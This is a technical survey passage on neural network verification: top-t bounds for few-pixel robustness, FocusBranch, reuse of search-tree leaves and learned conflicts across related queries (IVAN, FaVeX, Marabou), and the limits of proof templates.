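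Top-t's advantage over the box grows with the size of the set. If 50 pixels contributed equally and t were 3, top-t would subtract 3/50 as much as the box does. If the set has exactly t pixels, the two bounds are identical. In tests on random sets of up to 200 pixels, top-t never had a lower success rate than the box, and it helped most when t was small or the set was large.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing it, so a proof based on linear bounds covers the whole hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull of a t-pixel ℓ0-ball consists of all images in the allowed box whose changes add up to at most t, where each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. With t = 3, the hull includes images in which six pixels each move halfway to a limit. A three-pixel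 attacker cannot produce these images, but the proof must still hold for them.

Dropping the box and keeping only the limit on the total change gives a much worse bound, because one pixel can then account for the entire change and go far outside its range. In the example, the bound is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. This shape has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels, but in the experiments it did worse than the plain box for t above 4, so volume is a poor guide to how well a region suits bound propagation.

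Top-t can in principle handle all 784 pixels of an image in one query. If that query succeeded, coverings would be unnecessary. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried this on the first 100 test images for each network with t = 1, the weakest possible attacker, and compared the results with Calzone's exact answers.

| Dataset and network | Correctly classified | Robust at t = 1 | Proved in one top-t query |
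|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 0 |

PGD in a network's name means that its training included attacked images. For every network except the fully connected one in the first row, the single query fails to verify many or all of the robust images, and a larger t makes the proof harder. Coverings are therefore still needed, but the new bound lets them use fewer, larger sets.

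Adding top-t to CoVerD made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures come from the hardest benchmarks, with the largest t tested for each network, eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. CoVerD without top-t was sometimes faster, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

### Fixing some of the pixels

All these methods require one set to contain *all* t changed pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Each of its subproblems has a pixel set S and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S. At level t, the subproblem is CoVerD's query with the top-t bound. At level 0 with an empty set, it is the single query for the whole image.

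The levels in between are new. For t = 5, the subproblem ({a, b}, 2) covers all 79,396,460 pixel sets that contain a, b and any three other pixels. Verifying all 306,936 pairs would prove robustness to every five-pixel attack, while covering the same attacks with 50-pixel sets would take at least 1.15 million proofs. The bound is still easy to compute, using the l lowest contributions inside S and the t − l lowest among all remaining pixels.

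When verification fails for a pair, FocusBranch adds each possible third pixel to it. The triple {a, b, c} is also a subproblem of the pairs {a, c} and {b, c}, so a proof for either one covers the triple too. The verifier therefore checks only triples whose three pairs have all failed. FocusBranch samples subproblems at every level beforehand to estimate which level to start at, much as Calzone samples sets of different sizes.

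At t = 5, on 11 networks and with a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 instances, CoVerD with top-t verified 375, and plain CoVerD verified 100. The 740 instances exclude images for which Deng and colleagues already knew of an attack. The short limit puts CoVerD at a disadvantage, since its own experiments allowed five hours.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the new subproblems with that of better hardware use, because FocusBranch bounds many subproblems in one batch and CoVerD with top-t cannot. On one fully connected MNIST network, CoVerD with top-t verified 31 of 70 images, FocusBranch restricted to level t verified 56, and the full FocusBranch verified 61. The restricted version divides the problem in essentially the same way as CoVerD with top-t, so most of the gain on this network seems to come from batching and other implementation differences, and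 only five images from the new levels. On convolutional networks the planner seldom picks a level below t, and Deng and colleagues credit the improvement there to batching.

Large networks remain difficult for all of these verifiers. On the MNIST network with almost 35,000 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine correctly classified images at t = 3, taking 13 minutes on average. Deng and colleagues did not attempt larger t because the bounds were so loose that verification relied heavily on the MILP solver.

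## Reusing the search tree of an earlier query

When a complete verifier finishes a query, its search tree records which neurons it split. The next query on the same network may need the same splits, even if neither query's input region contains the other's. The verifier can then start from the leaves of the old tree instead of searching for those splits again.

### Starting from the leaves

Take two unstable neurons, r1 and r2. Suppose the verifier split r1 first, proved the active half at once, and had to split r2 in the inactive half. The tree then has three leaves:

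- r1 active
- r1 inactive and r2 active
- r1 inactive and r2 inactive

The verifier stores only these lists of phases, not the bounds. For the next query it computes fresh bounds on the new region, adds the phases of each leaf as constraints, and bounds each leaf separately. If these bounds prove the postcondition on every leaf, it holds on the whole region. If the postcondition cannot be proved on a leaf from its bounds, the verifier splits that leaf further, as in any branch-and-bound search.

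Reusing the leaves is sound for any new region. Every input makes r1 either active or inactive, and if r1 is inactive, r2 is either active or inactive. So every input belongs to one of the three leaves, and the verifier has bounded all three for the new query. This argument does not depend on the old query's verdict or bounds, so even the postcondition may change. A template is a proof about one postcondition, whereas a list of leaves only splits the problem into cases.

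The toy network from the beginning has a tree of the same shape, with the phases of the first neuron swapped. Its inputs ranged over [−1, 1] and its postcondition was y < 2.5. If the inputs instead range over [−1.1, 1.1], the old verdict doesn't cover the added inputs, and a single pass gives y ≤ 3.3, which is too loose to prove the postcondition. But the three old leaves each give an upper bound of 2.2, so three bound computations are enough to prove it. A search from scratch needs five, because it also bounds the root and the node where z1 is active, and fails at both.

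If the inherited tree has S nodes, the verifier skips its (S − 1)/2 internal nodes, so pure reuse saves at best just under half of the bound computations. The running time can fall by more, since the verifier also skips choosing the splits. On a graphics processor, it can also bound all the leaves in one batch, while a search from the root needs a new batch for every level of the tree.

Reusing the old leaves wastes work when the next query is easier. If the inputs of the toy network range only over [−0.5, 0.5], one pass at the root proves y ≤ 1.5, but a verifier that starts from the old leaves bounds three subproblems. The waste is much larger with hundreds of inherited leaves. Old splits can also become useless. If r1 is active throughout the new region, the two leaves with r1 inactive contain no inputs, and requiring r1 to be active in the third leaf adds nothing.

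Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, introduced tree reuse for a different situation, where the query stays the same and the network changes, for instance because a developer rounds its weights to 16 or 8 bits. The phases still make sense for the new network as long as it has the same neurons. In their worked example, a search from scratch takes nine bound computations and a search from the old leaves takes five. Their tool, IVAN, also removes splits that barely improved the bounds in the original search, which reduces the number to three. Across five networks and two levels of rounding, plain reuse ran at 0.75 to 2.51 times the speed of a fresh search, and the full tool at 1.25 to 4.43 times. The speedup depends heavily on how similar the networks are. When Ugare and colleagues randomly perturbed every weight by 10%, IVAN was slower than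 a fresh search on four of the five networks.

### Verified explanations

Searches for verified explanations produce long chains of similar queries on the same network. A verified explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the predicted class stays the same when the other features change by up to ε each. To check a candidate set, the verifier fixes the features in the set and lets only the others vary.

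*VeriX* (2022) goes through the features once. For each feature, it checks whether the prediction stays the same when that feature varies together with all the features already found to be irrelevant. If so, it adds the feature to the irrelevant ones, called invariants; otherwise it keeps the feature in the explanation. An image with 784 pixels therefore takes 784 queries. If the verifier is sound, the result is a valid explanation. If the verifier is also complete, letting any single feature in the explanation vary as well would allow the prediction to change.

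De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, illustrate the chain on a small classifier for breast cancer data with nine features. The first five turn out to be invariants. The sixth produces a counterexample, so the next query frees features 1 to 5 and 7. Each query frees at least one feature that the last successful proof held fixed, so a stored verdict cannot settle it. But the network is the same and the regions differ in only one or two features, so the same neurons are likely to need splitting. In this example, the query that frees features 1 to 5 and 8 produces exactly the three-leaf tree above, and the next query, which also frees feature 9, can start from it. (Such chains suit the reuse of learned conflicts as well.)

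### What FaVeX reuses

De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, combines leaf reuse with three other changes, and only an ablation can separate their effects.

FaVeX first tries to settle many features with one batch query. It frees all 784 pixels of an MNIST image together, and if the proof fails, it tries the two halves in turn. A successful query that frees 392 pixels replaces 392 single-pixel queries. To make batch queries more likely to succeed, FaVeX bounds the effect of each feature alone beforehand and puts the most harmless ones first. Each batch query gets a tenth of the normal time limit.

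VeriX+, the successor to VeriX described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), also uses binary search. Unlike VeriX+, FaVeX stops batching features after the first failure on a single feature and handles the rest one by one. By then most of the easy features are gone, and further halving would mostly produce failed queries.

The published pseudocode also repeats some queries. If a batch fails and its first half then succeeds, the query for the second half frees exactly the same features as the query for the whole batch. If the whole-batch query found a counterexample, storing that result would make the repeated query unnecessary.

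FaVeX also reuses leaves from earlier verifier calls. After each call, it stores the phases for both the closed and the open leaves, because it needs both to cover every combination of phases. When a call times out, however, the pseudocode stores no leaf for the current subproblem, which it has already removed from the list of open ones. A later search from the stored leaves would never examine that combination of phases and could report an unsafe query as safe. The implementation, as De Palma and colleagues describe it, avoids this problem because it doesn't inherit leaves from a call that timed out. After a timeout, it starts from scratch if it is handling features one by one, and during binary search it returns to the leaves from before the timeout. It also discards the leaves when there are more than k of them, a limit that De Palma and colleagues tuned on separate images.

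The last technique in FaVeX speeds up the search for counterexamples. Every feature in an optimal explanation needs one, and an explanation can have hundreds of features. The attack on the previous query ends at a point z that is misclassified or close to it. FaVeX keeps z and varies only the newly freed features, from 128 starting points in parallel. This restricted-space attack searches a small part of the region, so it can miss counterexamples, but it cannot produce a false one because the verifier runs the network on each candidate to check the predicted class.

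### How much of the gain comes from the tree

The tests used four networks. Two are fully connected with two hidden layers, one with 10 neurons per layer (20 ReLUs) and the other with 50 (100 ReLUs). The other two are convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, CNN-3 with about 24,600 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000. De Palma and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. All methods used the same branch-and-bound verifier and ran on one graphics processor.

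On the two convolutional networks, many queries run out of time. When that happens, the usual definition adds the feature being tested to the explanation and holds it fixed in later queries. De Palma and colleagues instead mark the feature as unknown and leave it free, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. With the usual definition, computing explanations for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 took about seven hours per image and produced no counterexamples. With the new definition, it took 1.8 hours per image and produced 467, and the explanations were less than 3% larger.

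The table gives the average time per image in seconds. The first column corresponds to VeriX and the second to VeriX+. Each later column adds one component, and the last adds the switch to single features, which completes FaVeX. The averages cover 100 images for the fully connected network, ten for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and dataset | One by one | Binary search | + leaf reuse | + restricted attack | Full FaVeX |
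|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×50, GTSRB | 688.2 | 476.6 | 275.5 | 55.4 | 30.5 |
| 2×50, CIFAR-10 | 468.2 | 197.6 | 110.9 | 25.1 | 13.9 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

On the network with 100 ReLUs, leaf reuse made binary search 1.73× as fast on GTSRB and 1.78× as fast on CIFAR-10. The restricted attack gave a further speed-up of 5.0× on GTSRB and 4.4× on CIFAR-10, and switching to single features gave another 1.8× on both. The combined speed-up over binary search was 15.6× on GTSRB and 14.2× on CIFAR-10. On a logarithmic scale, leaf reuse accounts for about a fifth of this total.

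The share from leaf reuse looks larger when measured in seconds. On GTSRB it saved 201 of the 446 seconds, or 45%. But De Palma and colleagues added leaf reuse first, when there was the most time left to save, and they report no run of the full algorithm without it. The closest is a run with k = 25, in which the verifier discards any tree with more than 25 leaves. This raised the time from 30.5 to 41.0 seconds on GTSRB, but only from 13.9 to 14.4 on CIFAR-10, where the larger trees hardly mattered. Smaller trees were still available in both runs, so these differences understate what leaf reuse contributes.

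On the smallest network, with 20 ReLUs, and on MNIST with the 100-ReLU network, the verifier calls a mixed-integer solver at the root and never builds a tree of its own, so there are no leaves to reuse. FaVeX was still 13 times as fast as binary search on GTSRB with the 20-ReLU network (26.1 seconds against 345.5), so a speed-up of more than ten times doesn't require tree reuse.

On the convolutional networks, leaf reuse had no measurable effect on the time, which changed by between −0.6% and +1.4%. The savings on these networks come from the restricted attack and the switch to single features. They are small on CIFAR-10, where the full FaVeX took only 5% less time on CNN-7 than going through the features one by one.

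De Palma and colleagues attribute the failure of leaf reuse to the number of neurons. With tens or hundreds of thousands of ReLUs to choose from, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Undecided queries probably contribute too, because leaf reuse saves no time on a query that the verifier still can't settle. On CNN-7 with MNIST, the verifier left about 305 of the 784 pixels undecided with leaf reuse and 309 without it.

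For CNN-3 on MNIST, FaVeX took 613 seconds with stored leaves capped at k = 25 and 786 seconds with no cap, 28% longer. Inherited splits can evidently slow verification on that network. IVAN's pruning is meant to remove such splits, but FaVeX uses a simplified version of IVAN without pruning, so its experiments don't show whether pruning would help on a fixed network.

Another option is to shorten the chain itself. *FAME* (Boumazouza, 2026) drops the fixed order of features and uses linear bounds to discard irrelevant ones while the set of allowed changes shrinks step by step. On medium-sized to large networks, it produced smaller explanations than VeriX+ in less time.

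## Reusing learned conflicts

With cached leaves, a verifier doesn't have to choose splits again, but it still has to bound every leaf on the new region. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of that bounding by storing the combinations of ReLU phases that an earlier search ruled out, so the verifier can skip them in later queries. Unlike cached leaves, which work for any later query on the same network, these combinations remain ruled out only for some queries, so the method needs a rule for when to reuse them.

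### Conflicts and refinement

When a branch-and-bound verifier closes a subproblem, it has shown that no input in the region X both puts the split neurons in the chosen phases and produces a forbidden output in Y. That set of phases is a conflict. Write r for "neuron r is active" and ¬r for "neuron r is inactive". If the phases ℓ1, …, ℓk form a conflict, every counterexample to the query must break at least one of them, which gives the clause

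¬ℓ1 ∨ ¬ℓ2 ∨ … ∨ ¬ℓk.

The toy network's search for y < 2.5 closed three leaves, which give three conflicts: {¬r1}, {r1, r2} and {r1, ¬r2}. The conflict {¬r1} means that no input with a negative z1 gives y ≥ 2.5. Inputs with a negative z1 still exist and make up half of the region.

A query (X2, Y2) is a refinement of a query (X1, Y1) on the same network if X2 ⊆ X1 and Y2 ⊆ Y1. Every conflict of (X1, Y1) is then also a conflict of (X2, Y2). Suppose ℓ1, …, ℓk is a conflict of (X1, Y1), which means that no input in X1 with its output in Y1 produces all these phases. Any input in X2 with its output in Y2 also lies in X1 and has its output in Y1. Its phases are the same in both queries because they depend only on the input and the network, so it cannot produce all of ℓ1, …, ℓk either.

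A conflict learned on a smaller input region may not hold on a larger one. Suppose a neuron's input is x − 0.15 and the region is centered at x = 0. At radius 0.1 the neuron's input is at most −0.05, so the neuron cannot be active and {r} is a conflict. At radius 0.2 the input can reach 0.05, so the neuron can be active and {r} may no longer be a conflict. Enlarging the set of forbidden outputs can also invalidate a conflict. If the toy network's postcondition tightens to y < 1.5, {¬r1} is no longer a conflict, because the input (0.9, −1) gives z1 = −0.1 and y = 1.9.

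The proof does not require the old search to have finished, because the verifier proves each conflict separately. Conflicts learned before a search ran out of time or stopped at a counterexample are still valid.

### The algorithm

The verifier gives each query an identifier and stores the query's conflicts under that identifier. A new query comes with a list of the earlier queries it refines, and the verifier loads their conflicts into a SAT solver. Elsaleh and colleagues use CaDiCaL as the SAT solver and built the method into Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs.

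At each node of the search, the verifier passes the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver, which checks whether they can be completed without violating any clause. If they can't, the verifier closes the node without computing bounds. Otherwise, the clauses may force some phases. Suppose an earlier query left the conflicts {r1, r2} and {r1, ¬r2, r3}. When the new search splits r1 and takes the active side, the first conflict forces r2 to be inactive, and the second then forces r3 to be inactive. One split therefore makes three neurons linear. This is sound because any counterexample in that branch would need these phases.

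If the node stays open, the verifier bounds it as usual. If bounding closes the node, the verifier records the phases on the path as a new conflict under the current query's identifier.

Several conflicts together can close a much larger part of the tree than any one of them. Suppose the earlier search split r1 first, closed everything on the active side in 100 leaves, and then ran out of time. The clauses from those leaves rule out every assignment with r1 active, so the new search closes that side with one call to the SAT solver. This saves up to 199 bound computations, though a fresh search on the smaller region might have needed fewer.

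Learned conflicts are useful only when the earlier query ended in a counterexample or a timeout. If the earlier search proved its query, the clauses would rule out every assignment and the SAT solver would end the search at the root, but the stored verdict already proves any refinement of that query.

### Searching for the largest safe radius

A radius search keeps a lower limit, the largest radius proved so far, and an upper limit, the distance from the image to the nearest counterexample found. It first queries the midpoint. A proof raises the lower limit, and a counterexample lowers the upper limit to the counterexample's distance. If a query times out, neither limit changes, and the search tries the radius a quarter of the way up the interval, then the radius three quarters of the way up.

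Each query inherits conflicts from all earlier queries with a larger radius. For example, a search might start with limits of 0 and 0.08. The query at 0.04 times out, and the next query, at 0.02, inherits its conflicts and succeeds. The limits are now 0.02 and 0.08, and the query at 0.05 inherits nothing because both earlier radii are smaller. If it finds a counterexample at distance 0.044, the next query, at 0.032, inherits from the queries at 0.04 and 0.05. The search never goes below a radius it has proved, so every inherited conflict comes from a query that found a counterexample or timed out.

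Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the radius of each of 1,000 MNIST test images to a precision of 0.001, on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Conflict reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35×, and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185. On average, the search recorded 107.4 conflicts per image, and inherited conflicts forced 8.2 phases.

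These averages most likely cover only the images that at least one version finished, which is at most 345 of the 1,000. Neither version determined the radius for the remaining 655 or more. The averages cannot cover all 1,000 images with the unfinished ones counted at the time limit, because the limit would then have to be at least 315.6 seconds, the baseline's average. The 815 images that the incremental version left unfinished would add at least 0.815 × 315.6 = 257 seconds to its average, more than the 233.5 seconds reported.

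The gain may also depend on how the verifier finds counterexamples. α,β-CROWN tries a gradient-based attack before it starts branching. Davis and Wu (2026) ran it on four image benchmarks in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, and the attack found every counterexample. A query that ends before branching leaves no conflicts, so a radius search on α,β-CROWN would reuse conflicts mostly from queries that timed out.

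### Splitting the input region

When a query times out, a verifier can cut the input region in two and query each half. Both halves, and any pieces later cut from them, refine the original query. Elsaleh and colleagues cut the widest input range at its midpoint and let each piece inherit the conflicts of every region that contains it. The two halves cannot inherit from each other because they share only the points on the cut.

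Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on a controller that docks a simulated spacecraft, whose state has four variables. A Lyapunov certificate, a function that decreases as the spacecraft approaches its goal, proves that the controller will get there. Training alternates between fitting the certificate and verifying it, and each counterexample goes into the training data. The full training run produced 680 queries, of which they excluded the 189 that the verifier settled without splitting. On the other 491, conflict reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92×. With reuse, the verifier finished all 491 within 20 minutes each, while the baseline finished 489.

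Leaving out the 189 easy queries hardly changes the speed-up. The first attempt has a limit of five seconds, so these queries took at most about 945 seconds in total, compared with roughly 41,300 seconds for the other 491 without reuse and 21,600 with it. Over all 680 queries, the speed-up would still be about 1.88×. The two baseline timeouts matter slightly more. If each counts as 1,200 seconds, the speed-up on the other 489 queries could be as low as 1.80×.

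The choice of time limits probably matters more than either. The limit grows by half with every split, from 5 seconds to 7.5 for the halves and 11.25 for the quarters. If every attempt on the first three levels times out, the verifier has spent 5 + 15 + 45 = 65 seconds without a result and still has eight pieces to check. The baseline discards this work and conflict reuse recovers part of it, so the speed-up also depends on how much unfinished work the schedule produces.

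### Explanation searches

In an explanation search, whether a query refines an earlier one depends on the order in which the search frees features. If a query that frees a batch of features fails, the next query frees only part of the batch, so it refines the failed one. If the query succeeds, the next one keeps those features free and frees others as well, so it does not refine the earlier query. When De Palma and colleagues' algorithm tests features one at a time, no query refines an earlier one from that phase, because each frees a feature that the others held fixed, though the algorithm can still reuse cached leaves.

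Elsaleh and colleagues test features in batches and let free features take any value, instead of changing by at most ε. Their pseudocode repeats some queries, as FaVeX's does, but if the first attempt timed out, the repeated query inherits the conflicts from that attempt and can build on them.

The test used a convolutional network for the GTSRB traffic signs. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any conflicts in failed or timed-out queries, and the results cover only those 70. Their average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features within the same time budget, a reduction of about 0.5%. If reuse changed nothing on the other 930 images, the average reduction over all 1,000 would be 0.3 features. Reuse helped only after about 20 seconds. Before that, the baseline sometimes did slightly better, because recording conflicts takes time and there were few to inherit.

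### How a few forced phases can save so much time

In the spacecraft test, inherited conflicts forced only 1.7 phases on average, yet the time nearly halved. That number looks too small to account for the time saved, and the reported averages allow a rough check of whether it is.

| Task | Time saved | Forced phases | Time saved per forced phase | Time per recorded conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
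| Radius search | 82.1 s | 8.2 | 10.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Input splitting | 40.2 s | 1.7 | 23.6 s | 5.6 s |

The last column is the incremental version's time divided by the number of conflicts it recorded, a crude estimate of how long Marabou needs to close one subproblem. In both tasks, a forced phase saved about as much time as closing four or five subproblems. That is plausible, because forcing a phase removes the whole subtree under the opposite phase. In a full tree with ten levels of splits, forcing a phase at the root removes 512 of the 1,024 leaves, and forcing one at the last level removes a single leaf. Saving four or five subproblems would put the typical forced phase two or three levels above the bottom.

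The estimate attributes all the savings to forced phases, which could be wrong for three reasons. First, Elsaleh and colleagues don't separately count the nodes that the SAT solver closed outright, each of which may save more than a forced phase. Second, for input splitting, they describe the 1.7 as an average per task in one place and per attempt in another, and one task can involve many attempts. Third, their version of Marabou can keep the encoded network loaded between queries and change only the constraints on inputs and outputs. If the baseline rebuilds the encoding for every query, some of the speed-up comes from avoiding that step rather than from reusing conflicts.

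### What cached leaves can do that conflicts cannot

The verifier proves cached leaves again for each new query, but it uses a learned conflict in place of a proof. Reusing a conflict when the new query does not refine the old one can therefore give a wrong verdict. In the toy network, if both inputs range over [−1.3, 1.3], the input (1.3, 0) activates both neurons and gives y = 2.6, which violates y < 2.5. A verifier that reused the conflict {r1, r2} from the region [−1, 1] would skip the case where both neurons are active. If it also reused the other two conflicts from that region, it would report the network as safe.

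On a refinement, though, conflicts have two advantages. The verifier does not have to bound the excluded combinations again, and it can split neurons in a different order, since the clauses apply whatever the splitting order. A verifier could also combine the two methods. An unfinished search has both closed and open leaves, and the closed ones stay closed on a refinement, so the verifier could start from the open leaves alone.

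### Shorter conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues say their method is limited because a recorded conflict may contain splits that the contradiction did not need. In the toy network, suppose the verifier splits z2 first, takes the active side, and then splits z1. It closes the leaf with z1 inactive and records {r2, ¬r1}. But {¬r1} is enough, because y is at most 2 whenever z1 is inactive. The shorter conflict also applies when z2 is inactive, so it excludes twice as many combinations.

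*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a verifier built on Marabou, finds shorter conflicts by examining the proof for each closed subproblem. The proof is a weighted sum of the network's equations. The sum is zero for any real input, but the subproblem's bounds on the variables keep it below zero, so no input satisfies the subproblem. PICID checks which bounds the sum uses and traces each one to the input region, the forbidden outputs or a split. The conflict contains only the splits found this way.

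In principle, a verifier could also recompute such a sum with the bounds of a query that is not a refinement. If the result is still below zero, the conflict holds there too, and the check takes far less arithmetic than bounding the subproblem. Isac and colleagues instead use the sums to produce proofs that an independent program can check. Checking proofs this way would help with reuse, because most verifiers round their numbers and occasionally give wrong answers. A subproblem closed by mistake becomes a clause, and every later refinement inherits it. In Isac and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the independent check, and for the one query with an unsound answer, the proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

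### Lemmas from probing

Davis and Wu, who also co-wrote the conflict reuse paper, look for conflicts before the search starts. For each phase of each unstable neuron, their program fixes the neuron in that phase and runs one quick bound computation. If a phase is impossible, the other phase holds throughout the query. If fixing r1 forces r2 to be inactive, the program stores the implication r1 → ¬r2, which is the same as the conflict {r1, r2}. The implications also shorten conflicts found later. If r1 implies r2, the conflict {r1, r2, r3} reduces to {r1, r3}.

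With a limit of 20 minutes per query, using this within single queries let Marabou prove 137 MNIST queries instead of 102, and 124 instead of 99 on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. α,β-CROWN proved one to four more queries on each of four benchmarks.

Removing subproblems saves less time in α,β-CROWN than in Marabou. On ACAS Xu, the average number of subproblems in Marabou's proofs fell by 54% and the time by 47%. On one CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN examined 71% fewer subproblems but took only 10% less time, because it bounds subproblems in batches. Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse only in Marabou, where they measured speedups of 1.35× to 1.92×. Inherited conflicts would probably give a smaller speedup in α,β-CROWN, even if they pruned just as much.

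Davis and Wu suggest carrying the implications from one query to the next but have not tried it. A radius search could probe once at its largest radius and reuse the implications at every smaller one. This would spread the probing time over all the queries in the search. On MNIST, probing averaged 135 seconds per query, or 19% of the total time. However, probing at a large radius finds fewer implications, because looser bounds force fewer phases. Davis and Wu describe the implications as facts about a network on an input domain, but some may also depend on the forbidden outputs, and any that do carry over only to full refinements.

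### Reuse without refinement

Elsaleh and colleagues also suggest using conflicts to choose splits, for instance by splitting first on the neurons that appear in them most often. That would be sound for any later query on the network, because the choice of neuron affects how long a search takes but not whether its proof is correct. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) had already trained a rule for choosing splits, using reinforcement learning on past queries to one network. The rule reduced average verification time compared with modern hand-designed rules.

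Some mixed-integer solvers can also start from the saved state of an earlier problem. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses this ability when the property changes. It argues that earlier methods do not support systematic reuse across different radii, inputs and networks. That is too strong for radii alone, because conflicts carry over from larger radii to smaller ones. Conflicts cannot carry over between balls of equal radius around different images, because neither query refines the other. The experiments use SYMPHONY, which the paper says should not count as a state-of-the-art baseline, so any speed-up over a cold start may not hold for faster verifiers.

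## When templates do not save time

Fischer and colleagues tested templates on networks trained to keep patch boxes narrow. That training probably raised the templates' match rates. Das and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Static Analysis Symposium, tried templates on networks trained in other ways and on other kinds of query. In 19 of their 48 test runs, the usual templates made verification slower. They attribute the slowdowns mainly to unstable neurons.

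### Why dissimilar queries need loose templates

A neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in every template that contains the query, because the template's range for that neuron contains the query's. A template T that contains the queries Q_1, …, Q_q must therefore satisfy

Unstable(Q_1) ∪ … ∪ Unstable(Q_q) ⊆ Unstable(T).

This argument compares ReLU inputs, but the templates in the earlier examples stored a layer's values after the ReLU. The same rule applies to those templates one layer later, because the affine step preserves containment. A template that contains a query after layer k also contains it at the ReLU inputs of layer k + 1.

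If the queries have different unstable neurons, all of those neurons are unstable in a template that covers every query, and the verifier has to over-approximate at each one. The template can have few unstable neurons if the queries all share the same few.

Suppose a layer has five neurons with inputs z1 to z5, and the postcondition is that their five ReLU outputs add up to less than 2.5. In each of four queries, one neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1] and the other four range over [−1, −0.5], so those four output zero. The sum is at most 1, and the verifier can prove each query on its own.

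If all four queries vary z1, the smallest box around the four states is the same as each state, and one template covers all four queries. If the queries instead vary z1, z2, z3 and z4 respectively, the smallest box around the four states lets each of these inputs range over [−1, 1], so the sum can reach 4 and the template fails. A template for three of the queries also fails, because the sum can reach 3. A template can cover two queries, so the verifier needs two templates.

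The box for all four queries contains the point where z1 to z4 all equal 1. This point violates the postcondition, although no single query contains it, so a more precise verifier would not help. In a deeper network, the ReLU approximations in later layers add more imprecision. The verifier could use more templates or more complicated shapes, but both make the containment checks take longer.

### Jointly stable neurons

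To measure how much the unstable neurons differ between queries, Das and colleagues define the share of jointly stable neurons. For q queries, a layer with n neurons and a threshold p between 0 and 1, it is

J_p = |{ j : |{ i : neuron j is stable in Q_i }| / q ≥ p }| / n.

J_p is the share of neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. At p = 1, it is the share that are stable in every query, which equals one minus the share of neurons in the union above. If J_p falls steeply as p rises, different queries have different unstable neurons.

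In the example where all four queries vary z1, that neuron is unstable in every query and the other four are stable in every query, so J_p is 80% for every p above zero. When each query varies a different input, neurons 1 to 4 are each stable in three of the four queries and neuron 5 is stable in all four. J_p is then 100% up to p = 0.75 and drops to 20% at p = 1.

| Share of queries to cover | J_p, same neuron varies | J_p, different neurons vary | Stable neurons in the template, different neurons vary |
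|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 75% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

A neuron that is stable in a template is stable in every query the template contains, so if the template contains a fraction ρ of the queries, its share of stable neurons is at most J_ρ. If J_ρ is low, any template for that many queries has many unstable neurons. A high J_ρ does not guarantee many stable neurons, because each neuron may be stable in a different set of queries. In the table, J_ρ is 100% at ρ = 75%, yet a template for three queries has only two stable neurons out of five.

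The measure also misses neurons that are always active in one query and always inactive in another. If a neuron's input lies in [0.5, 1] in one query and in [−1, −0.5] in another, the neuron counts as jointly stable because it is stable in both, but a template for both queries has to include [−1, 1]. Das and colleagues note this problem but found no such neurons in their experiments.

Even perfect joint stability doesn't guarantee a match, because the queries' intervals can still lie far apart. Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [1, 2] in one query and over [10, 11] in another. The neuron is always active in both queries, and it would also be always active in a template with the range [1, 11]. But that range is ten times as wide as either query's, and the ReLU passes all of it on to the next layer.

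This seems to happen on CIFAR-10. In networks with standard or PGD training, the early layers have high joint stability but match very few queries. Das and colleagues suggest that the bounds of individual neurons in these layers differ too much between queries, and that the layers have not yet reduced the images to features of their class.

A low match rate may also be due to a poor template. The study builds its one template from a ball around the image, without using the queries, so a low rate doesn't show that no good template exists. The results therefore apply only to this way of building templates, and a better method might match more of the same queries.

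### Match rates by layer and training method

The study used 12 networks, all with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, there was one network for each of six training methods:

- standard training, with no attempt at robustness;
- PGD, which trains on the worst change an attack finds for each image;
- SABR, which propagates bounds over small, selected parts of the region around each image;
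- TAPS, which combines bound propagation with PGD;
- CURE, which aims at robustness against several kinds of change at once;
- CertifiedPatchDefense (CPD), which computes bounds for adversarial patches.

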